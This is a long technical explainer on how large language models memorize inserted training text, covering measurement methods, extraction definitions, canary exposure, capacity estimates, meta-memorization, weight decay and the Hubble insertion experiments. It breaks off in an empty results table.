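# How language models memorize inserted text: mechanisms, number of copies and timing

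## What memorizing a text means and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which are adjusted during training on a very large corpus. Most of what the model learns from that corpus is general, such as grammar, style and facts that thousands of documents repeat. It can also retain particular passages closely enough to reproduce them word for word, which researchers call memorization. This matters because a memorized passage may contain someone's address, be under copyright, or hold the answers to a test that developers later use to grade the model.

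In an ordinary corpus, nobody knows exactly how often a passage or its near-copies appear. Researchers therefore use inserted text, passages they add to the training data themselves so that they know how often and when each one appears. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) created biographies by filling a template with invented personal details. One describes Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, on May 15, 1968, and includes her university, email address and a long random identification code. Researchers can then test what a model retains after training on, for example, a corpus of 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) that contains 16 copies of such a biography.

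Whether a model reproduces a memorized detail depends on the prompt. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model supplied a missing detail with close to 100 percent accuracy when the prompt contained the biography up to that point. It did much worse with only the person's name. The models never produced the identification code from the name alone, although they did when the prompt contained the full text before it.

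A model's output is an imperfect guide to what it memorized. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay on copyright, argues that memorization happens during training and that regurgitating a passage is a symptom of it. Consistent with this view, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) states that some memorized sequences are not extractable, and that a model cannot have memorized content if neither the content nor a near-duplicate was in its training data.

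### What training does to the weights

At every position in a training text, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that comes next in the text. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0.69 nats if the correct token had probability 0.5, and 4.61 nats if it had probability 0.01.

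The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved. Each training step, or update, averages the gradients over a batch of text and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

A batch in the Hubble runs holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so a single biography contributes very little to the average gradient. Later updates from other text change the same weights and may undo the biography's effect. Most optimizers also keep a running average of recent gradients, so a copy of the biography continues to move the weights for some steps after its own batch.

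The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model's weights, and developers usually lower it as training proceeds. Wei and colleagues lowered it from 0.0004 to 0.00004 along a cosine curve, after a short warm-up. In the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it falls linearly to zero. The model therefore sees an early copy at a higher learning rate than a late one, but it also has more training left during which it can forget the early copy.

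Weight decay separately shrinks the weights toward zero. In its usual form, each update multiplies a weight by one minus the product of the learning rate and a decay coefficient. At Hubble's peak learning rate and its coefficient of 0.1, this removes 0.004 percent of the weight per update. Over 48,000 updates, these reductions add up for any weight that gradients don't restore.

Both Hubble and OLMo 2 are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position and passes it through a stack of blocks, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. In the larger Hubble model, it is 4,096 numbers wide and runs through 36 blocks. Inside a block, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes the vector at each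 position separately. When the model is prompted for Dora Sloan's university, heads can carry information from the name to the last position, and MLP layers can use it to raise the probability of one college. Researchers disagree about which of these parts store a memorized passage. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) cites earlier work that located such passages in MLP layers and other work that located them in attention heads.

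### Likelihood gain

Experimenters can detect memorization without generating text by comparing two models. They train both the same way, except that the treated model trains on the inserted text and the control model does not. They then compare the average log-probability per token that each model assigns to the text. The likelihood gain is the increase in this average caused by training on the text. A gain of 0.02 nats per token makes a typical token about 2 percent more probable, and a gain of 0.7 nats doubles its probability.

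However, the raw difference between the two models can overstate memorization, because inserting documents can also affect similar documents that were left out. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2 with documents inserted. They grouped similar documents in pairs and randomly chose which one of each pair to insert. Scientific papers that were not inserted still rose by 0.0421 nats per token, a side effect of inserting related papers. Inserted papers rose by 0.0232 nats more than their held-out partners, and only this second figure measures the effect of training on the particular paper.

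Measuring the gain at several points in training also shows how it fades. The surviving fraction is the share of a text's peak likelihood gain that remains at the end of training. If the gain peaks at 0.10 nats soon after the model trains on a copy and is 0.02 nats when training stops, the surviving fraction is 20 percent.

Training on a text can clearly raise its likelihood while leaving the model very unlikely to reproduce it in full. If the tokens of a 50-token passage have an average log-probability of −2 nats, the whole passage has a log-probability of −100, or a chance of about 4 in 10^44. A gain of 0.02 nats per token multiplies that chance by 2.7, which is easy to detect over many documents but far too small to make extracting one practical. For the passage to appear once in a thousand samples, its average log-probability would have to rise to about −0.14, a gain of nearly 1.9 nats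 per token. Wei and colleagues observed a similar gap when they inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The passages' likelihood was significantly higher at 4 copies, but exact reproduction began to differ only at 16.

### Verbatim, near-verbatim and probabilistic extraction

Verbatim extraction means prompting a model with the start of a training text and getting the exact continuation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the standard definition. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if the k-token prompt that comes right before it somewhere in the training data makes the model output the string under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. If the training data contain "My phone number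 is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

The result of an extraction test depends on the lengths of the prompt and the continuation. A longer continuation gives the model more chances to make a mistake, which makes success harder to attribute to chance. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt and continuation are usually 50 tokens each, and that the field tends not to accept outputs shorter than 50 tokens as valid evidence. Other studies have used 25 or 32 tokens for each part, or prompts of up to 500 tokens. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-2 correctly produced the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159" and the first 799 when prompted with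 "pi is 3.14159".

Greedy decoding also has a weakness, because the most probable next token does not always begin the most probable passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, traced one case token by token in Pythia 12B, an open research model. The greedy output matched the training text for 36 tokens. The true 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the passage diverged. Under the yes-or-no test, the passage therefore counts as not memorized, although every later token of the true text would have ranked first if the true 37th token had been chosen.

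Hayes and colleagues therefore compute the probability that the model produces the exact continuation when it samples its tokens, as deployed systems commonly do. In their example this was 16.2 percent. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, so a user in this example would need about six attempts on average, and 14 for a 90 percent chance of success. Researchers can calculate q without sampling by feeding the model the whole text in one pass and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the continuation.

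An exact-match test also misses outputs that differ only slightly from the original. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) argued for a looser definition that accepts small differences, and later work counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions between the output and the original. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 1 13B the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy output differed from the book only by an ellipsis in place of a period, so the exact-match and looser definitions would classify it differently.

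| Measure | Result for the same passage and model |
|---|---|
| Verbatim, greedy | Not extracted |
| Near-verbatim, greedy | Extracted, one edit away |
| Verbatim, probabilistic | Probability 0.1431 |
| Near-verbatim, probabilistic | Probability at least 0.3579 |

The last figure is a lower bound because it sums only the three continuations that Cooper and colleagues examined. Changing two tokens of a 50-token passage already gives more than a trillion variants, too many to check one by one. For verbatim probabilistic extraction, they count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.001, and this passage's probability is more than 100 times that threshold.

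### Canaries and the exposure score

Deliberate insertion of secrets goes back to *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018). Carlini and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, a design older than the transformer, on five megabytes of financial news to which they had added one sentence with a social security number. When prompted with the sentence through the first three digits, the network completed the rest, although its roughly 600,000 parameters were far too few to store the whole corpus. They called an inserted record of this kind a canary. It contains a secret made up at random, so nothing else in the corpus helps to predict the secret.

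Because the experimenters chose the secret from a known set, they can ask how highly the model ranks it among all the alternatives. This gives the exposure score:

exposure = log2(number of possible secrets) − log2(rank of the true secret)

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the model gives the true code the highest probability, its rank is 1 and the exposure is log2(10,000) − log2(1) = 13.29, the maximum. At rank 100, the exposure is log2(10,000) − log2(100) = 6.64. Exposure rises by one point each time the rank halves. If the model has retained nothing, the true code ranks near the middle on average, and Jagielski (2023) points out in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that this corresponds to an exposure of about 1, not 0.

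Exposure scores for different kinds of secret are not comparable. An exposure of 10 puts a four-digit code at about rank 10, where someone who can test guesses could easily find it. The same score puts a nine-digit number at about rank 977,000 out of a billion.

Exposure can also reach its maximum when extraction by greedy decoding fails. Carlini and colleagues inserted "The random number is 281265017", and the model ranked this number above every other nine-digit number. But the model's most likely first digit was 0, so greedy decoding got the first digit wrong. With a four-digit code, for example, a model could give probability 0.30 to a first digit of 0, divided evenly among the thousand codes that begin with 0, so that each has probability 0.0003. If it gives 0.20 to a first digit of 2 and is almost certain of the remaining three digits of the true code, the true code has a probability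 near 0.20. That is hundreds of times the probability of any code beginning with 0, but greedy decoding still starts with 0.

The opposite error is to count a code as memorized when the model copied it from the prompt. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) test each model on four-digit codes with the correct code shown in the prompt, hidden, or replaced by a different one. If the model outputs the replacement, it is copying from the prompt.

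### What the model would do without the text

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that when a model exactly reproduces 50 tokens of a known training document, the most parsimonious explanation is that it stored them. This inference is strong for a paragraph of distinctive prose, but much weaker for a list of consecutive numbers, which the model can continue by counting, or for a software licence that appears elsewhere in the corpus with small changes. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed sequences that a model could complete from the training data, retrained the model from scratch and found that it still completed about 40 percent of them. They therefore reserve "extraction" for completions of text that was demonstrably in the training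 data. Even when a predictable text was in the data, the model might have completed it without having trained on it.

What settles it is a comparison with a model that never trained on the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as

average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

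To estimate it, they trained 400 small models for each of three corpora, each model on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models saw any given document and about 300 did not. They measured performance as the share of tokens a model predicted correctly from the preceding text. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than the others did. A formulaic report on stock options scored only 0.04, because the corpus held many reports from the same template and models predicted it about equally well whether or not they had trained on it.

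A low score therefore does not mean that the weights hold nothing of the text. They surely hold the template, which the model can still learn from the other reports when one is removed. Insertion experiments largely avoid this ambiguity, because the control model is trained without any copy of the text and the experimenters screen the corpus for overlaps. They also need far less compute. Hundreds of training runs are impractical for a large model, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) continues the search for less demanding substitutes. Huang and colleagues need only two runs. They start both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model, and continue on the same data except for the inserted sequences. An earlier checkpoint can itself serve as a control. In some cases where a model seemed to have memorized a passage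 from a single occurrence, a checkpoint from before that occurrence could already produce the passage.

A treated model can assign a passage a higher likelihood than a control model does because it learned the content, so the difference alone doesn't show that it memorized the wording. To test for wording, Wei and colleagues inserted one of two sentences with the same meaning and checked which one the model then assigned a higher probability. The inserted version had the higher probability with as few as 4 copies.

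### Copy count, density, placement and spacing

"Sixteen copies" can describe very different training runs. The copy count is the total number of presentations, that is, of occasions on which the model trains on the text. Where training passes over a corpus several times, as with the small networks in *The Secret Sharer*, one occurrence in the data gives several presentations. Copy density is the copy count divided by the amount of training data in which the copies are spread. Placement is the point or interval in training at which they appear, and spacing is the number of updates between one copy and the next. Hubble's two corpus sizes, which take 48,000 and 238,500 updates, give a worked example with 16 evenly spread copies:

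| Training run | Copy count | Placement | Copies per billion tokens | Average spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 16 | Whole run | 0.16 | 3,000 updates |
| 500 billion tokens | 16 | Whole run | 0.032 | About 14,900 updates |
| 100 billion tokens | 16 | Last quarter | 0.64 | 750 updates |

Moving from the smaller corpus to the larger one cuts the density of copies to a fifth, spaces them about five times further apart, and makes training much longer. If the model retains less, any of these changes could be responsible. Moving the copies into the last quarter of the shorter run quadruples their density, but they also arrive at a lower learning rate, with little training left to overwrite them. Experiments that aim to separate these factors have to vary them while keeping the number of copies fixed. Banaei and colleagues, for instance, packed four copies of some papers into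 a window of 1 percent of the run, about 240 updates, and spread the copies of other papers across the whole run.

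## Theory and synthetic data: storage capacity and speed

A model can build up a memory of a biography from sixteen copies only if updates made thousands of steps apart push its weights in compatible directions. One well-developed explanation of how this happens treats a transformer's weight matrices as associative memories, which pair input vectors (keys) with output vectors (values) and return a value when given its key. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the idea of associative memory to several neural models from 1972.

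### How a training step stores an association

When a model reads "Dora Sloan was born in", attention heads assemble a vector at the last position, which serves as the key. An MLP layer compares this key with each row of its first weight matrix, and a row that matches well activates a hidden unit. The unit then adds its column of the second weight matrix, the value, to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) developed this interpretation and conjectured that each row detects a pattern in the preceding text, while the corresponding column favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. In this example, the model names the right city, Phoenix, if the column favours that token.

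Gradient descent writes associations into a weight matrix in a simple way. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, set out an identity, known since the 1960s, for any linear layer under plain gradient descent:

final weights = initial weights + sum over all training inputs of (error signal × input)

The error signal is a vector that points in the direction the layer's output should have moved, scaled by the learning rate. Its outer product with the input is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the error signal times the j-th number of the input. When the layer later receives a new input, each term in the sum adds its error signal to the output, in proportion to the dot product of the old input and the new one. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, so a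 text whose input is perpendicular to the new one contributes nothing. Copies of the same passage produce nearly the same input, so their contributions add up.

Under this identity, later training never removes a term from the sum. Irie and colleagues conclude that nothing in such a layer is forgotten, and that only retrieval can fail, because other terms outweigh the right one. In real training, however, weight decay shrinks old terms at every update, and the layers below keep changing, so the same prompt may produce a different key later.

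### Two biographies with overlapping keys

A small example shows how stored pairs interfere. Suppose the training data also include a Dora Stone, born in Boston. Let the key for Sloan's prompt be (1, 0) and the key for Stone's be (0.8, 0.6). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8 because the prompts are similar. The layer starts with all weights at zero, chooses only between the two cities, and trains with a learning rate of 1.

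At the start, each city has a probability of 50 percent. One copy of Sloan's sentence produces an error signal of +0.5 for Phoenix and −0.5 for Boston, and the update raises the probability of Phoenix to 73 percent on Sloan's prompt. Because the keys overlap, the update also raises Phoenix to 69 percent on Stone's prompt, where the correct answer is Boston. A copy of Stone's sentence then produces a larger error signal, and the resulting update also lowers Phoenix on Sloan's prompt to 47 percent, slightly below its starting value.

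| Training so far, alternating Sloan and Stone | Phoenix on Sloan's prompt | Boston on Stone's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One copy of Sloan only | 73% | 31% |
| One copy of each | 47% | 64% |
| Two copies of each | 51% | 70% |
| Three copies of each | 56% | 74% |
| Ten copies of each | 79% | 85% |

With perpendicular keys, one copy of each sentence would have brought both to 73 percent. Repetition is necessary when the keys overlap, because most of each update goes into the part that the keys share, where the updates from the two sentences are opposed and largely cancel. The updates accumulate in the part where the keys differ. Stone's sentence stays ahead throughout because its copy always comes last.

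A real layer holds far more than two pairs. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) splits the output for a stored key into a signal, which is the key's own value, and noise, which is the sum of the other values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with the stored key. The noise grows with the number of pairs, but a language model can tolerate some of it because it only has to rank the right token first. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that with random keys, a d by d weight matrix can store close to d² pairs, apart from logarithmic factors. Perpendicular keys would allow only d pairs. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can store a set of facts in either its attention weights or its MLP, so the theory alone doesn't determine where a trained model stores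 them.

The number of copies a pair needs also depends on how common the other pairs are and on the optimizer. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) analyses pairs whose frequency falls as a power of their rank. Each pair contributes to the first gradient in proportion to its frequency, so the common pairs dominate it. With vectors of d = 1,000 numbers and frequencies proportional to rank^(−1.5), one large-batch step of ordinary gradient descent recovers on the order of the 10 most frequent pairs. Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across directions, recovers on the order of 10,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Over many steps, both methods approach the same limit of about d² pairs, so Muon's advantage is mainly that it stores the rarer pairs earlier.

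### How many bits a parameter can hold

Theory predicts how fast capacity grows but not how large it is, so researchers have to measure its size. If a model assigns a text probability p, specifying that text with the model's help takes −log2(p) bits. Specifying a token chosen at random from 1,024 takes 10 bits without the model. If training raises the probability of the right token to one half, specifying it takes only 1 bit, and the weights supply the other 9.

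For ordinary text, this saving reflects both memorization and generalization, because a model that knows English needs fewer bits even for a sentence it never saw. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026) separate unintended memorization, the information a model holds about a specific dataset, from generalization, the information it holds about the process that produced the data. They eliminated generalization by training on random sequences, in which no token helps to predict another, so the whole saving counts as memorization. Total memorization stopped increasing once the dataset was large enough, and from that plateau they estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

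Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. On larger datasets, the models memorized more until they reached capacity. When the datasets grew further, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize. A plausible reason is that, for the same number of bits, storing a pattern found in thousands of documents lowers the loss far more than storing the details of a single document.

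If 3.6 bits per parameter also held for the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model, the model could store about 29 billion bits. That is 0.29 bits for each of its 100 billion training tokens, too few to memorize most of its corpus. A single biography needs at most a few thousand bits, a negligible part of the total. Capacity therefore limits how much a model memorizes overall, but is a poor predictor of whether it memorizes a particular inserted text.

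Other experiments give lower figures, partly because they train differently. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest transformer that could memorize a given number of random facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. With every parameter counted, the six largest datasets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, and the figure was levelling off. They also report that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the model, which seems inconsistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter, but that result leaves out the embedding table, which holds one vector for each entity. For the largest set, 49,920 facts, the table held 99 percent of all parameters, and the rest of the network had only 4,617.

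Basareh and colleagues also showed how much such estimates depend on training. They allowed up to 40,000 presentations of each fact and tuned several settings, including weight decay. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the table had to grow faster than the number of facts. They cite an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li on synthetic biographies, in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations of each fact but only 1 bit after 100. Measured capacity is thus an upper limit that models approach when each fact is repeated many times, and inserted texts are usually repeated far less.

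In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) measured both capacity and the number of presentations each text needs. They generated 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits and trained transformers to predict each bit from those before it. They sampled the sequences from a Zipfian distribution, in which a sequence's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. In their longest runs, of 200,000 updates with 256 sequences each, the most frequent sequence appears about 4.2 million times and the rarest about 42 times. They count a sequence as memorized once the model predicts at least 90 percent of its bits correctly on average. The model can't reach perfect accuracy because the first few bits aren't enough to identify the sequence.

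They trained models with 12 layers and models with a single attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. In both, the number of memorized sequences grew in proportion to the parameter count, at about 0.01 sequences per parameter for the 12-layer models and 0.005 for the single-attention-layer models. At 100 bits per sequence, that is 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. This estimate is rough because a sequence that only just passes the 90 percent threshold may take up closer to 53 bits than 100, while a fixed, untuned learning rate probably kept the models below their true capacity.

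| Experiment | What the models memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | About 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, larger datasets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 100-bit sequences | 0.5 to 1 |

### Why memorization speeds up

Larger models hold more, but they also need fewer presentations to memorize a given text, which is harder to explain. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, offer an account based on free capacity. They trained small two-layer transformers on random labels, estimated a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, and found that the time to memorize a dataset depended almost entirely on the fraction f of that capacity it would fill:

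passes over the data ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1 × f)

A dataset that fills 40 percent of a model's capacity takes about 1,030 passes. The same dataset fills 20 percent of the capacity of a model twice as large and takes about 110 passes. The formula is a fit to values of f between 0.02 and 0.51, and Song and Ye do not claim to derive it from a mechanism.

Nguyen and colleagues observed that a model of fixed size memorizes faster as it trains, which free capacity cannot explain. Rarer sequences take longer to reach the threshold because they come up less often, but they need fewer presentations to reach it. In the 12-layer models, a sequence ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many. The learning rate was constant, so larger steps late in training cannot be the reason. The researchers call the effect meta-memorization, meaning that a model learns to memorize new sequences more efficiently by memorizing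 many others.

From this pattern they derive how the memorization rate grows. Let r(t) be the number of bits that a presentation at training step t stores. Suppose the model draws sequence k with probability p_k and memorizes it at step τ_k, after n_k presentations. If presentations simply add up, the stored amount is the probability times the accumulated rate, and the model has memorized the sequence when this reaches the sequence's length N:

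p_k × R(τ_k) ≈ N, where R(t) = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(t)

The rest follows from comparing exponents:

- Frequency falls with rank as p_k ~ k^(−ρ), so R(τ_k) must grow as k^ρ.
- The measured number of presentations falls as n_k ~ k^(−α). Since n_k ≈ p_k × τ_k, the time of memorization grows as τ_k ~ k^(ρ−α).
- If the rate grows as r(t) ~ t^β, then R(t) ~ t^(β+1), and so R(τ_k) ~ k^((ρ−α)(β+1)).
- The two expressions for R(τ_k) agree only if (ρ − α)(β + 1) = ρ, which gives β = α/(ρ − α).

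The Zipfian distribution has ρ = 1. For the 12-layer models, α was about 0.7, which gives β ≈ 2.3, so the rate grows about fivefold each time training doubles in length. For the one-layer models, α was about 0.85, which gives β ≈ 5.7 and a fiftyfold increase per doubling. Because this α is close to 1, a small error in it changes β a lot. β would be 4 if α were 0.80 and 9 if α were 0.90. The derivation also leaves out forgetting between presentations. Within each architecture, models of different sizes shared the same exponent, but in larger models the acceleration extended to rarer sequences before it stopped.

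Nguyen and colleagues also ran a more direct test that does not depend on this derivation. After 40,000 updates, they replaced all the training sequences with new random ones. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, because the old sequences didn't help predict the new ones. It then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training, for both common and rare sequences. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation, but most needed more.

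### What attention and MLP layers contribute

If no content carries over to the new sequences, the model must have kept some general skill. Nguyen and colleagues propose that attention learns a reusable way of identifying a sequence from the part seen so far, while the MLP stores what comes next in each sequence. In the two-Doras example, attention would learn to produce keys that overlap less.

They tested the storage half of this proposal by swapping components. They saved a one-layer model just before the change of data and again after another 40,000 updates, by which time it had lost the original sequences. They then put the old MLP weights into the later model, kept its attention weights, and tested it on the original sequences without further training. Accuracy rose above chance, so the old MLP does hold information about the sequences, but only part of the original recall returned.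 Attention may have changed during the later training and stopped producing the keys under which the old MLP had stored the sequences, or the old attention weights may have held some of the content. Testing the old attention weights with the new MLP would help distinguish these explanations.

To examine the other half, they showed the model 1,000 sequences it had never trained on and recorded the attention and MLP outputs at 25 positions. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify the sequence from these outputs. Probes using attention outputs soon exceeded 80 percent accuracy and kept improving as the model trained, while those using MLP outputs levelled off well below 50 percent and later declined. This is consistent with the MLP turning the identity of a sequence into a prediction of its next bit and discarding other information.

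The attention patterns suggest how this works. Individual heads read from fixed sets of positions, regardless of the current position. For example, a head that always reads bits 3, 17 and 40 gives the MLP the same information at bit 60 as at bit 90, so the MLP can recognize the sequence at either point.

In another test, Nguyen and colleagues copied the model every 50 updates, froze the copy's attention weights, and trained only its MLP on new sequences for up to 1,000 updates. Copies made later in training reached higher accuracy, and accuracy was higher where the probes could identify sequences more easily from the attention outputs. Models whose attention weights were zero from the start failed to learn the training sequences, and copies of them showed little or no improvement over time. These results show that a trained model can store new text without changing its attention weights,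 but that attention must supply information about the context. They don't show that attention alone accounts for the speed-up, because each copy also started with a trained MLP.

A simplified mathematical model supports this part of the proposal. In it, a few heads compress each sequence into a short key, and a separate memory stores recent sequences under their keys. Once the heads had learned good keys for one set of sequences, Nguyen and colleagues froze the heads and switched to another set, and accuracy soon returned to about its earlier level. In principle, then, good keys are enough for fast storage. But this memory copies each sequence in directly, whereas a transformer has to store it through gradient updates.

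### From random strings to ordinary text

Random strings make it easy to rule out generalization, but they also remove much of what determines how a language model stores a passage. A sentence from a news report is partly predictable from grammar and common knowledge, so a model needs to store fewer bits in its weights than it would for random tokens. Similarly, when Basareh and colleagues added simple regularities to their facts, such as relations that hold in both directions, as between siblings, well-tuned models memorized the same number of facts with a smaller width. A capacity measured on random data therefore cannot be used to calculate how many news reports a model can memorize.

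The training data also differ, since the transformers in the meta-memorization experiments were trained only to memorize sequences that recurred many times, whereas a language model sees most of its corpus once or a few times. Whether language-model training teaches attention the same skill is an open question. Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints of Pythia memorize inserted sequences more readily. This fits meta-memorization, but later checkpoints are also better at language in general and so may have less of each sequence left to store. Freezing attention in a pretrained model such as Pythia would separate the two explanations more directly.

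The component swap and the probes were both done on models with one attention layer. In a model with 36 blocks, attention layers receive the output of the MLPs below them, so a stored passage could be spread across attention layers and MLPs even if the division of labour between them held in a single layer.

### Weight decay and the minimum frequency

Interference is one way to lose an association. Weight decay is another, and it acts whether or not a competing text appears. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, worked out what this means for rare items. In their simplest model, each item has a single strength. A presentation closes a fraction η of the gap between this strength and its full value, and every step then removes a fraction d of whatever strength there is. If the item appears with probability p per step, its average strength settles at the following share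 of its full value:

(1 − d)ηp / (d + (1 − d)ηp)

The share is close to 1 for frequent items and close to 0 for rare ones. It equals one half when p = d/((1 − d)η), and this value of p acts as a soft threshold. The threshold rises with stronger decay and disappears without decay.

At Hubble's peak decay of 0.004 percent per update, an item would have to appear about once every 2,500 updates to keep half its strength, if each presentation closed 10 percent of the gap to full strength. Sixteen copies in the shorter Hubble run would be 3,000 updates apart, which is slightly too far. The 10 percent is a guess, and with 1 percent the item would have to appear every 250 updates. Lowering the learning rate would barely change this threshold in this simple model, because it weakens decay and the effect of each presentation by about the same factor.

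Gao and colleagues then trained a small network on 512 arbitrary associations with different frequencies. At a decay of 1.2 percent per step, it retained only 1.3 percent of a chosen group of rare associations. When they sampled this group about 3.4 times as often, it retained 82 percent. With no decay, the extra sampling made almost no difference, because the network already retained the associations. With the same decay and the same number of copies, the network gave the right answer an average probability of 0.42 if the extra copies came early and 0.72 if they came late. Without decay, the gap was only 0.02. However, the late copies also lowered the probability of the right answer for the other associations from 0.51 to 0.14.

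These results support a frequency threshold in a small network, but not the formula for it. Under the formula, doubling a small decay rate should double the required frequency, but in the network the required frequency rose about eightfold. The decay was also far stronger than in ordinary pretraining. At the network's decay rate of 1.2 percent per step, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to less than 0.1 percent of its initial size over 600 steps. Under Hubble's settings, about 35 percent of the initial size would remain after 48,000 updates.

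The evidence for larger language models is less specific. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared pretrained models' loss on their training data with their loss on new text. The gap narrowed steadily as weight decay increased, so models with stronger decay retained less that was specific to the training data. But the gap is an average over the whole corpus, so it would be about the same whether decay removed rare passages entirely or weakened all passages a little.

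## Insertion experiments: the number and density of copies

Insertion experiments can show what happens to one rare passage, which a gap averaged over a whole corpus can't. They are especially useful when experimenters choose the number of copies of each passage at random, because text that recurs in an ordinary corpus differs in other ways from text that doesn't. Software licences, for example, recur often and are also easy to predict, so an observer can't tell whether a model reproduces one because it saw many copies or because the wording is predictable.

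### The same texts in a smaller and a larger corpus

Hubble's eight core models have about 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues trained each of these four combinations once with inserted texts and once without. The inserted texts include 1,000-character passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies like Dora Sloan's, chat logs and test questions. The researchers inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, but used only 0, 1, 16 and 256 for the smaller collections. Far fewer texts were inserted 256 times than once.

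Wei and colleagues inserted each copy into a training sequence at a boundary between two documents, with the usual end-of-document markers. They then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the copy. Inserted copies are formatted like other documents but, unlike some of them, never run across two sequences. The researchers also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, to keep the copy counts accurate. Together, the copies make up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

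With so many texts in one run, copies of one text might affect the memorization of another. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one of the three groups of inserted material: copyright, privacy or test questions. Each model behaved like the model trained with all three groups when tested on its own material, so interference between the groups was small.

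At the same copy count, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens retained less on nearly every task than the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend larger corpora to reduce memorization of sensitive text.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues had already observed the effect with test questions in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They inserted some questions into the training data and measured how much more accurately the model answered these than questions it had never seen. With 12 copies, a 124-million-parameter model was 18 percentage points more accurate on the inserted questions after about 5 billion training tokens. In a run of about 37 billion tokens, they could no longer distinguish the difference from zero.

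Model size works in the opposite direction. When Bordt and colleagues held the training data at 7 billion tokens, four copies gave an advantage of 5 points in the 124-million-parameter model and 20 points in one with 1.6 billion parameters. Hubble allows a similar comparison through a membership test, which uses a model's loss to tell inserted texts from texts that received no copies. The score is the probability that a random inserted text has a lower loss than a random text from the other group, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These are the scores after training on 500 billion tokens:

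| Inserted text | Parameters | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
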